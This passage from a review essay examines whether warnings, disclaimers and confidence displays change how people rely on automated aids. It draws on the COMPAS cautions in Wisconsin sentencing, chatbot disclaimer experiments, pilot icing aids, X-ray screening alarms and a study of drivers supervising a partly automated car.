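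Two aids with the same error rate may also fail for different reasons. Short (2026), in *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use and corresponding attitudes*, asked people to decide whether a school should close because of expected snow. In one experiment, with 208 participants, the forecasting aid erred because the weather is hard to predict. In another, with 163, the errors came from the algorithm. A head teacher can do little about the first kind of error except allow for it, because a second forecaster would face the same unpredictable weather, but another forecast might expose the second kind at once. A warning that the aid is "wrong 20% of the time" would be true of both aids and would not tell the head teacher whether a second forecast was worth getting. To decide that, the operator needs information about each individual output, such as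 a confidence value for each forecast.

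## Do general cautions on risk scores and chatbot answers change decisions?

Most warnings about automated outputs don't include an error rate or indicate which outputs are wrong. They name weaknesses only in general terms, such as old data or a tendency to make things up. Judges in Wisconsin are supposed to read such a caution with every score from a widely used risk-assessment program, and chatbot users see a shorter one on the same screen as the answers.

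### The cautions that Wisconsin requires

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing further crimes. Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. COMPAS uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to calculate scores from one to ten for pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

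Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a presentence report with Loomis's COMPAS risk scores attached, all high. The report already contained a caution from the Department of Corrections that it was "very important to remember" that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison.

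The prosecutor nonetheless presented the scores as factors in choosing the sentence, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued on appeal that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its secret formula, it described a group rather than him, and its calculation took his gender into account. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but set conditions on the use of COMPAS at sentencing. Under some of these conditions, a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised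 safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The court also required warnings. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must include the rules above and should make these points in writing:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- Because the scores come from group data, they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
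- Some researchers have questioned whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, who wrote the opinion, expected these cautions to help judges assess a score's accuracy and how much weight to give it. She quoted the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who had argued that people in the justice system are likely to misuse such tools unless they fully understand their limits.

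A judge could read all five cautions and still not know how much weight to give the score. The opinion mentions a review of earlier studies that put the predictive validity of COMPAS between 0.50 and 0.73, but the required cautions include neither figure. On the scale researchers normally use, 0.50 means that the score is no better than a coin toss at telling who will reoffend, and 1 means that it is always right. A judge should ignore a score with a validity of 0.50 but give some attention to one with a validity of 0.73. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the Supreme Court had repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

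Only the caution about minorities hints at which scores might be wrong. It came partly from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputes this finding. Even a judge who accepts it would find it hard to act on, because discounting high scores only for black defendants would mean sentencing people partly by race, and defendants have a due process right against that.

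The Department of Corrections gives its own staff more practical guidance. It expects them to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of mitigating or aggravating circumstances that the assessment does not account for. That at least gives staff a reason to look for such circumstances.

Loomis's own case provides a little evidence about cautions. The trial judge had the Department's caution in front of him and still cited the score when he ruled out probation. He later explained that he had used it only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record, and if so, the five new cautions could not have changed the sentence either. But he was defending a decision after the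 fact, and people are poor at identifying what influenced them, as shown by the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that did not exist.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, in another separate opinion, tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it or place full confidence in it. Even under this distinction, a score that a judge weighs along with everything else will sometimes change the sentence. Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt Law School made a similar point at the time, telling ProPublica that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the court says about determinative factors.

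### An experiment with the court's own warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. According to Max Planck Law's short account of the same title, the experiment used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail.

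The warnings affected participants' estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. They also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings more effective by rewriting them in accessible language and telling participants explicitly that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. The results were essentially the same. In another version, participants saw the prediction straight away instead of first deciding without it, so they had no earlier answer to stick to. The court's warnings still did not change bail decisions. Including more cases of violent crime made no difference either, whether the machine predicted crime in general or violent crime in particular.

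As with the courier's detours, a lower estimate need not change the decision. Suppose a participant refuses bail whenever she thinks the risk of reoffending is above 50%. If her estimates for the fifty cases were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the warning lowered each by five percentage points, she would change her mind only in the two or three cases she had put just above 50%. An experiment could easily miss so small an effect, especially if each version had only a fraction of the 878 participants.

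The failure to improve accuracy is harder to excuse, because the court wanted better judgements, not just more doubt. The most likely reason is that participants had nothing to check the score against. People who read a warning in the tissue-picture experiments could look at the picture and count, but nobody can see from a defendant's file whether he will reoffend. Knowing that the score is often wrong is little help to someone with no better way of predicting, which would explain why even the explicit statement about low accuracy had no effect.

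The researchers eventually changed participants' decisions. Feedback on each participant's answers, combined with a reward for correct ones, had a small and only weakly significant effect. Adding strong graphical warnings had a conventionally significant effect, making participants less likely to follow the machine's advice, but they followed it less when it was closer to the truth.

This is worse than discounting all predictions equally. Suppose that 70 of 100 predictions are right. Someone who accepts them all makes 70 correct decisions, and someone who rejects ten at random makes 66 on average. If nine of the ten rejected predictions are right, only 62 decisions are correct.

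It isn't clear why people rejected the better advice, but they may have overridden the prediction when it contradicted their own impression of the defendant. These may be the cases in which they should have followed it, because a statistical prediction is most useful when first impressions are misleading. The result doesn't show that graphical warnings alone would do the same harm, because people received them together with the feedback and rewards.

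### Would judges respond differently?

The participants in this experiment were laypeople making bail decisions that had no real consequences, while the Wisconsin cautions are for judges passing sentence. Judges might use a warning better because they deal with offenders every week, have the whole file, can question the lawyers, and know that a higher court may read their reasons. They are also bound by rules on what a score may be used for, and these rules may matter more than the cautions. A judge who must name other factors that independently support a sentence has to look for them, although one who has already decided on the sentence can usually find some.

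Bail depends largely on what the defendant may do next, whereas a sentence also serves to punish and deter. A risk score should therefore count for less at sentencing, and a warning about the score would have less room to change the decision.

On the other hand, professional experience has not been much protection elsewhere. Nearly all of the airline pilots in the simulator shut down a healthy engine after one false message. Judges also have trouble learning when a high score is wrong, because they may find out when someone they released commits another crime, but they never learn which of the people they imprisoned would have stayed out of trouble. Leniency also feels riskier to them because only mistaken releases end up in the newspapers. A judge who feels this way may refuse probation even at a fairly low estimated risk, so the estimate may still be high enough for refusal after the judge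 heavily discounts the score.

A judge will also read the same five cautions in one presentence report after another, while a participant in an experiment reads them once, with few distractions, shortly before deciding. If the warnings changed no decisions under those conditions, there is little reason to expect them to do more in court. The lay results are probably a fair guide to the effect of the written cautions on judges. They don't show the effect of the rule that judges must give independent reasons, because the participants did not have to follow it.

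### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

A risk score is a single number about one question, while a chatbot may answer a question about tax law correctly and invent a reference in the next sentence. Chatbot makers can't easily state one error rate that is true for every user, and most settle for a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. They recruited 400 people in the United States online and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many items were in two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans.

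People answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and answered again. The researchers had prepared right and wrong advice for the logic questions, and five levels of advice, from very low to very high, for the jars. Each participant received a random mix.

About 100 people saw the advice with nothing added. Another 100 saw it followed by a request to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, since the assistant might not have their full context. A third group saw the advice with red or pink shading on the words the model had generated with the least confidence. The last group saw the advice without the final answer, so they had to work it out from the argument or the calculation.

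The table includes only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means the person moved their estimate more than halfway towards the advised number, and "good" advice was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate.

| Group | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
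|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Shaded words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, people who read the disclaimer followed less wrong advice and, if anything, slightly more right advice, which is selective discounting. Bo and colleagues summarise this by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The ratio was 1.17 without the disclaimer and 1.62 with it (*p* = 0.04). The other two methods, shading words and leaving out the answer, did not raise the ratio significantly. Both made people reject more wrong advice, but people in these groups also seemed to reject more right advice.

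There are several reasons to be cautious about this success. The researchers compared this ratio twelve times (three methods, each tested on the logic questions and on three definitions of "following" for the jars), so one result of *p* = 0.04 would not be surprising even if none of the methods worked. The tests also appear to be one-sided, counting only differences in one direction. For example, in one comparison on the jars, two groups with the same rate of 0.80 have a *p*-value of 0.5, where a two-sided test would give a value close to 1. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.08 for the disclaimer. The result also depends on only two logic questions, so it might not hold for others.

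The disclaimer also did not significantly increase the number of correct answers. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% with the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had followed the model whenever it was right and kept their own answer whenever that was right, so there was plenty of room for a disclaimer to help.

On the jars, the disclaimer had a more general effect. People who read it moved less far towards the advised number on average (*p* = 0.03). Outright adoption fell from 32% to 21% for bad advice and from 47% to 39% for good advice, although only the first difference was significant. The average error was about 46% before people read the advice and 47% after, with no significant differences between the groups.

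The disclaimer probably had less effect because it asked people to verify the information when the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again. The disclaimer group spent hardly any more time on the advice than the group that saw the advice alone. The disclaimer may have made people more willing to keep the answer they already had. The experiment may overestimate a disclaimer's effect in real use, where many people will ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own to keep. It may also underestimate the effect, because people in real use can check the advice with a search engine.

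Bo and colleagues also mention an earlier classroom study in which a similar disclaimer made students less likely to over-rely on incorrect guidance from a language model. In the tissue-picture experiments, a general warning roughly halved errors in one and had almost no effect in the next.

### Trials with medical students and misinformation

Medicine is a harder test, because mistakes matter more and the right answer is often uncertain. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, ran a randomised trial of the standard warning with medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people deal with false answers from chatbots, report that the warning did not change how far the students followed the AI's diagnostic advice,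 compared with no warning.

This result is plausible, but by 2026 nearly all medical students must have heard that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The students in the group without a warning had very likely read the same sentence many times on ChatGPT's own website. The trial of Kıyak and colleagues therefore compares students who had just been reminded with students who had not. It is good evidence that repeating the familiar warning adds little, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people had never learned that chatbots make mistakes.

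The measure may also have hidden an effect. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, the disclaimer changed the rate of following wrong advice by 12 percentage points and the rate of following right advice by 5, in opposite directions. These changes would partly have cancelled out in a single figure for advice-taking.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, studied whether false information from an AI affects people's reasoning, and how to prevent this. They compared three countermeasures. The first was a simple disclaimer, like those on real platforms, that AI-generated information may be misleading. The second, called inoculation, was a longer message, shown beforehand, designed to lower trust in AI as a source. The third, debunking, corrected the specific false claim afterwards.

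The inoculation message lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but Blanchard and colleagues report that it did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific misinformation on their reasoning. This is a particularly clear case of people believing a warning without acting on it. The study did not directly test short disclaimers, but a single line mentioning possible errors is unlikely to do better than a message written specifically to discredit the source.

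A general warning can fail because people may trust AI less overall and still have no particular reason to doubt a plausible claim. The warning also gives them nothing to replace the false information with, so when they later have to explain or decide something, that information may be the only explanation they have.

### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that studies of chatbot errors often mix up scepticism, verification and reliance. *Scepticism* is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and *verification* is checking it against another source. In the courier example, scepticism corresponds to the courier's belief about the navigation unit, verification to checking the height signs, and reliance to the decision to drive on. They also distinguish attempting a check from succeeding, because someone may check an answer and miss the error.

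A disclaimer is meant to make users sceptical, but researchers mostly measure reliance. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Blanchard and colleagues classify the trials by Bo, Kıyak, Spearing and their respective colleagues as studies of reliance alone, although Spearing's team also measured general trust.

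A disclaimer could therefore fail for several reasons. The medical students may not have read the warning, may have already known what it told them, or may have wanted to check the diagnosis but had no quick way to do it. Each problem calls for a different remedy. Larger type might help if people don't notice the warning, but it wouldn't help someone who can't check a diagnosis.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. The effects are clearly mixed, but whether they are the weakest is more debatable. In Bo and colleagues' comparison of three measures, the disclaimer did best on the logic questions, and no method improved the balance on the jars. Blanchard and colleagues also describe this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings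 change awareness more readily than behaviour, but Bo and colleagues did not measure awareness of the model's fallibility separately, so their data cannot show that.

Their broader argument is more convincing. The measures that worked more reliably made checking easier, for instance by adding sources to an answer. Disclaimers are meant to prompt checking, but they don't make it easier. In one of the studies they reviewed, explanations alone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

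The review also gives a reason to be cautious about blanket discounting. In a study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean and colleagues, people who used a language model identified the relevant medical conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, about the same as people without one. The models alone identified them in 94.9%. Too much trust was probably not the main problem. A disclaimer that made people doubt everything the model told them even more could have left them worse off, at least on questions the model would have answered correctly.

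Outside the laboratory, Blanchard and colleagues point to lawyers who submit court documents with references that a chatbot invented. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 cases worldwide involving such false material. Many of the people involved must have seen a notice that the system makes mistakes, so notices do not prevent all such errors. But the database contains only failures, so it doesn't show how many lawyers read the notice and checked their references, or how many more false references there would have been without the notice.

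Organisations have reasons to post disclaimers whether or not they work. A disclaimer costs almost nothing and may offer some legal protection, although Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The same companies also advertise their assistants as reliable or expert, so customers get conflicting messages about accuracy, and the advertisement is usually larger than the disclaimer.

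### Can a disclaimer make people more confident?

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that a disclaimer can make people trust a chatbot more than they would have without one, because it makes the chatbot seem honest. The paper's subtitle, "How AI Disclaimers Create Overconfidence in High-Stakes Decisions", presents this as a finding.

The evidence is an exploratory survey of 52 people, most of them young and highly educated. They read short paragraphs of general information on finance, medicine or AI, some with persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Each paragraph had either no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. After each one, participants rated their trust in the information, the likelihood that it was correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, on scales from one to five, which produced 378 sets of ratings.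 They did not make any decisions.

Trust was fairly high, averaging 3.94. The average influence rating was 3.23 for small disclaimers, 3.40 for bold ones and 3.26 for banners, and these differences were not statistically significant. But people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so most of the rating can't be a response to the disclaimer. People may have chosen a number near the middle of the scale because the question made no sense to them, or had another paragraph in mind.

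The claim about confidence comes from open-ended comments. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence by making the AI seem aware of its limitations. Testing the claim would require comparing trust in the same paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. Todkar reports average trust by subject and by whether the paragraph contained persuasive phrases, but not by whether it had a disclaimer. The survey therefore shows that at least one person reacted this way, but not how common the reaction is or whether it outweighs the caution that disclaimers produce in others.

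The wording of the AI disclaimer adds to the uncertainty. It described the paragraph as "general information about AI systems" that might be inaccurate or incomplete, which is more like a note on an article about AI than the warning under a chatbot's answer.

A disclaimer may reassure some users, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes users more confident on average. The idea is reasonable, since people in the mine-detection experiment who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the system more than people who did not. But the experiment by Bo and colleagues is a better test for chatbots, and it gives the idea little support. They asked people how confident they were in their answers before and after the advice. On the logic questions, people who had read the disclaimer gained less confidence when they wrongly followed the advice than when they rightly followed it (*p* = 0.04), and no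 other group had a significant difference in this direction. There was no such difference on the jars. At the end, people in the disclaimer group also found the advice less helpful than people who had seen it without a disclaimer.

### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some tools that assess the risk of reoffending, to build and supply them in a way that allows effective human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force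 on 27 July 2026 and postponed it. The new dates, reported that month in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider could try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, but the students in Skitka's experiment who had learned about over-reliance and been told to verify every directive still followed 43% of the wrong ones.

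## Does it help to say when, where or why the automation fails?

An operator who knows only that one output in five is wrong has no reason to doubt any one output more than another. A more specific warning can provide one. Suppose 20 of the courier's 100 outputs are wrong, and the courier also learns from the manual that the unit's bridge heights are out of date in the old town. Thirty of the outputs concern the old town, and half of those are wrong. A courier who reads the height signs only in the old town finds 15 errors with 30 checks, while finding as many by checking outputs at random would take about 75.

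The same warning helps much less if the courier can't check the outputs. Each decision has two possible answers, so rejecting every old-town output would correct 15 errors and introduce 15 new ones. When wrongly accepting an output is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a specific warning therefore helps only if the operator can check the outputs it covers, has other evidence about them, or knows that most of them are wrong.

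Designers can show operators a confidence value beside each output, describe the conditions in which the aid fails, or explain why it fails.

### Confidence that changes from case to case

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared pilots who knew only a decision aid's overall reliability with pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots, half in each group, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The aid, based on a neural network, helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Briefing slides published by the US National Defense Industrial Association describe the display as showing both the current confidence level and how it changed over time.

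Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This matters because ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite recovery from ice on the wing, so a pilot who starts with the wrong one has to switch quickly.

This is good evidence that confidence values can improve decisions, since a stall is a bad outcome whatever the pilot thought of the aid. But a pilot can stall after accepting wrong advice or after rejecting right advice, and the display may have reduced either kind of error. Each group also had only 15 pilots. They flew 28 approaches each, or 420 per group, but a few unusually good or bad pilots could still account for much of a difference between groups.

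Another simulator experiment on an icing aid, by Sarter and colleagues, shows why pilots need to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice. Accurate information from the aid improved the handling of icing, while inaccurate information made it worse than in the baseline condition. The harm was greatest in unfamiliar icing conditions and with "command" displays, which give the pilot instructions, rather than "status" displays, which describe the condition of the aircraft. A status display leaves the pilot to choose the response, which may lead some pilots to compare the display with what the aircraft is doing.

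Confidence values also have to be lower when the output is wrong, or they flag the wrong cases. The shaded words in Bo and colleagues' experiment, which seemed to put people off right advice as well as wrong, may be an example. The shading measured the model's confidence in its choice of words, not the probability that a claim was true. A model can have low confidence in a word because a synonym would fit equally well, and high confidence in a name it has invented. Blanchard and colleagues mention a more promising approach, in which researchers matched a language model's explanations to its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

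### Alarms that display a likelihood

A *likelihood alarm* has several grades, such as one signal for a probable problem and another for a possible one. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviews earlier work and reports that operators generally trusted the less certain signals less and acted on them less. It cites experiments by Sorkin and colleagues (1988), Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), and Yang and colleagues (2017).

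*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports how often an aid that searches luggage images for forbidden items, such as knives and guns, gives each message. These frequencies show what the extra grades add. The table gives the expected numbers for 100 bags, 30 of which contain a forbidden item, with an aid that is right 90% of the time.

| Message | Bags with a forbidden item | Bags without one | Wrong advice |
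|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 24 | 3 | 3 of 27 |
| "Warning" | 3 | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| "Possible safe" | 2 | 7 | 2 of 9 |
| "Safe" | 1 | 56 | 1 of 57 |

The aid gives one of its two doubtful messages for only 16 of the 100 bags, but those 16 include six of its ten errors. A screener with a little extra time would do well to spend it on them. With an ordinary alarm that shows only "Danger" or "Safe", the same errors would be scattered among all 100 bags.

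The screeners in the experiment did not benefit from having four messages instead of two. At 70% and 80% reliability, they told dangerous bags from harmless ones about equally well with either. At 90%, they did worse with four than with two, and worse than the aid alone. This is odd, because the doubtful messages narrow the search most at 90%. At 70%, they apply to 64 of the 100 bags, so they hardly narrow it.

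This result is weak evidence because the sample is small. Only six people worked at each reliability level, so one confused participant could change a group's average considerably. Zhou recruited 21 people and analysed 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions.

However, the design does point to a limitation of confidence values. The doubtful messages appeared with images that were harder to search, where people also make more mistakes. If the operator and the aid find the same cases difficult, the operator can use confidence values to decide which cases to check, but not to work out the answer.

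Two other studies in the review by Du and colleagues had opposite results. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) used the same combat identification device as Wang and colleagues. They displayed the probability that its answer was right as either a pie chart or a "random mesh", and either integrated it with other information or kept it separate. With the integrated display and with the mesh, people relied on the device more appropriately and also became better at telling friends from enemies. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) asked people to find targets among simulated sonar returns, with rings that showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

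### Which probability does the operator need?

Du and colleagues suspected that results differed because researchers had calculated "likelihood" in different ways. One common measure is overall reliability. Another is predictive value, the probability that an alarm means a real problem or that silence means safety. Researchers have also used the hit rate (the share of real problems that set off the alarm) together with the share of harmless cases in which the alarm stays silent.

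An operator who hears an alarm needs to know its predictive value, the share of alarms that are genuine. This can be far lower than the hit rate, the share of problems that trigger an alarm. The courier's unit chimed at 90% of low bridges, but only 19% of its chimes were genuine. Du and colleagues expected people to have trouble working out the predictive value from the hit rate, since that requires Bayes' rule and a rough idea of how common problems are.

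They tested the three kinds of figure on 60 students, about 20 for each kind. In each ten-second trial, the students kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick and could switch to a second screen to search four drone photographs for a person. The photographs included a person in 15 of every 50 trials. A detector announced "Danger" when it recognised someone. The students did 50 trials with a detector that was right 74% of the time and 50 with one that was right 90%. The relevant figures stayed on the screen throughout.

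The poorer detector had predictive values of 54% for alarms and 92% for silence. Its hit rate was 87%, and it stayed silent in 69% of harmless cases. The table shows how often students in each group responded to an alarm by reporting the person without looking at the photographs (*compliance*) and how often they did not look at the photographs when there was no alarm (*trust in silence*).

| Figures that students saw | Compliance, poorer detector | Trust in silence, poorer detector | Compliance, better detector | Trust in silence, better detector |
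|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 32% | 47% | 58% | 80% |
| Predictive values | 18% | 84% | 48% | 91% |
| Hit rate and share of correct silences | 33% | 38% | 55% | 60% |

Students given predictive values trusted the detector's silence significantly more, while the differences in compliance could be due to chance. They did not miss more people. With the poorer detector, they were right in 86% of trials, compared with 84% and 85% in the other groups. They also checked less often when the detector was silent, which saved effort for the joystick task.

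Du and colleagues describe 92% as the ideal rate of trusting the poorer detector when it was silent, because it was right 92% of those times. This standard is mistaken because a student who can't tell which silences are wrong has no reason to check a random 8% of them. The student should check either all or none, depending on how much effort a check takes.

The scoring rules allow a better comparison. A correct answer earned up to five points, a wrong one earned nothing, and a student who reported a real person lost half a point for each second it took. Suppose an immediate report takes one second, and checking the photographs first takes two more and always gives the right answer. With the poorer detector, checking an alarm then gains an average of 1.75 points, while checking a silence gains 0.27. Either check also loses the student some points on the joystick task. It therefore probably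 makes sense to check alarms but not silences, and the students who saw predictive values came closest to doing this. Those who saw hit rates treated alarms and silences almost alike.

It matters which probability the operator sees, but students who saw only the overall figure had about the same total scores as those who saw predictive values. Both groups did better than those who saw hit rates, so the main practical conclusion is that manufacturers should not give hit rates by themselves.

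The choice of figure can't explain every disappointing result, because Fletcher's sonar rings showed a predictive value and still didn't help people find targets. The predictive values in Du's experiment helped people decide when to leave the photographs alone and do something else, but didn't help them find more targets. If likelihood displays mostly help with that decision, a study that scores only detection will show little benefit. The combat identification experiment is the clear exception, because some of its displays did improve detection. Its participants may have found it easier to combine the probability with what they saw of the target.

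### Describing the conditions of failure

A confidence value can't help with a problem that the automation has not detected. If a courier's navigation unit has no record of a new low bridge, it can't flag the bridge with a low confidence value. A description of when the unit fails, such as "bridges built in the last two years are missing", covers this case, as long as the courier remembers it and recognises a new bridge.

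According to Du and colleagues, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants that an automated system's reliability depended on the context and described it as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". The participants had to steer a moving symbol, manage fuel and monitor gauges, all at once. The system reset the gauges when they went wrong but sometimes failed to, and then the participant had to step in. These participants seemed to show no benefit in trust or performance compared with people in an earlier study who had not received this information.

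Du and colleagues class these percentages as hit rates and suggest that this is why they did not help. This explanation is not wholly convincing, because operators don't need Bayes' rule to use the percentages. A system that corrects 95% of faults in one context and 55% in another leaves nine times as many uncorrected in the second, so the gauges deserve more attention there. The operators may have been too busy with the other two tasks to act on the information. The comparison with an earlier study is also weaker than a comparison between two groups in the same experiment, because the studies may have differed in other ways.

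Cabrera and colleagues (2023) got better results by describing the kinds of case in which an AI tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that these descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance in three areas. Appropriate reliance includes accepting the AI's output when it is right, so this looks like the selective discounting that general disclaimers have mostly failed to produce.

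By 2026 there was still little evidence to confirm that it helps to tell operators when, where or why automation fails. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review, only three gave people cues about the content or context of an answer, and only Cabrera's told them where the AI goes wrong. No study compared high-risk and low-risk topics in the same experiment. A chatbot user who learns that legal references are often false may check them more, but nobody has shown how much more, or whether they would then check everything else less.

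### Drivers who knew about the car's limits

Operators may find a description of failure conditions hardest to use when they have only a few seconds to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied this on a test track with 106 Volvo employees. The drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed almost faultlessly while following another car. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a filled garbage bag. The obstacle had been briefly visible in a bend about 14 seconds before the driver would reach it, and the swerve left the driver about three seconds.

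In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked by itself. In the other two experiments, it did not brake. Sixteen drivers first read a two-page manual explaining that the car had limitations and that they were responsible for supervising it. Another 60 had half an hour of classroom training, usually some days before, where they learned that the car would not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. All 76 also received reminders if they looked away too long, and half of the classroom group received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

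Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The abstract describes all 21 as crashing with their eyes on it, but the glance data suggest the number was somewhat lower. Six of the 16 classroom-trained drivers who crashed looked away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, which leaves 15 of the 76 drivers (20%) who crashed without looking away during that time.

Looking at the road helped. In the classroom group, six of the nine drivers who glanced away in the last five seconds crashed, compared with ten of the 51 who did not. But one in five is still a high rate for drivers who were watching the road and had learned that the car would not stop for objects. Having hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Among drivers who were reminded to hold it, 30% crashed, compared with 23% of the other classroom-trained drivers.

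In interviews, many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Participants gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

The study does not establish whether telling drivers about the car's limits works, because it has no uninstructed group that faced the same danger. The uninstructed drivers were in the first experiment, where the car braked automatically. Only six of those 30 drivers steered away, and just one began before the braking. Without the automatic braking, more of them might have reacted, or most might have crashed. If most had crashed, a crash rate of 28% after instruction would be a considerable improvement.

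Among drivers who encountered the garbage bag and had only attention reminders, five of the 16 who had read the manual crashed, as did four of the 15 with classroom training. Groups this small could reveal only a very large difference, so these results don't show that the classroom training added nothing, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent crashes.

The drivers also had reasons to feel safe that they would not have on a real road. A safety driver rode with them, and some said that hitting an obstacle in a controlled test would probably not be dangerous. But they had supervised the car for only half an hour, and someone who has done so for a year without trouble may find it even harder to believe that they need to intervene now.

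The results cover only cases where the car was wrong, so they don't show whether instruction also made drivers take over when it was driving correctly. Needless takeovers would usually be a minor problem on the road, because an unnecessary touch of the brakes is much less serious than a collision. They might matter more if drivers became so tired of supervising that they switched off a system that prevents other crashes.

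### When an explanation of errors reassures

Explaining why an aid fails should help the operator recognise its failures, but it can also make them seem excusable. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students use an automated aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. After seeing it make errors, the students distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the extra trust was unwarranted.

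The explanation raised trust in the aid whether or not the aid deserved it. This is useful when the aid is reliable, because people who reject it after seeing a few errors also lose its correct outputs. But people gave more weight to wrong outputs as well as right ones, which is the opposite of blanket discounting.

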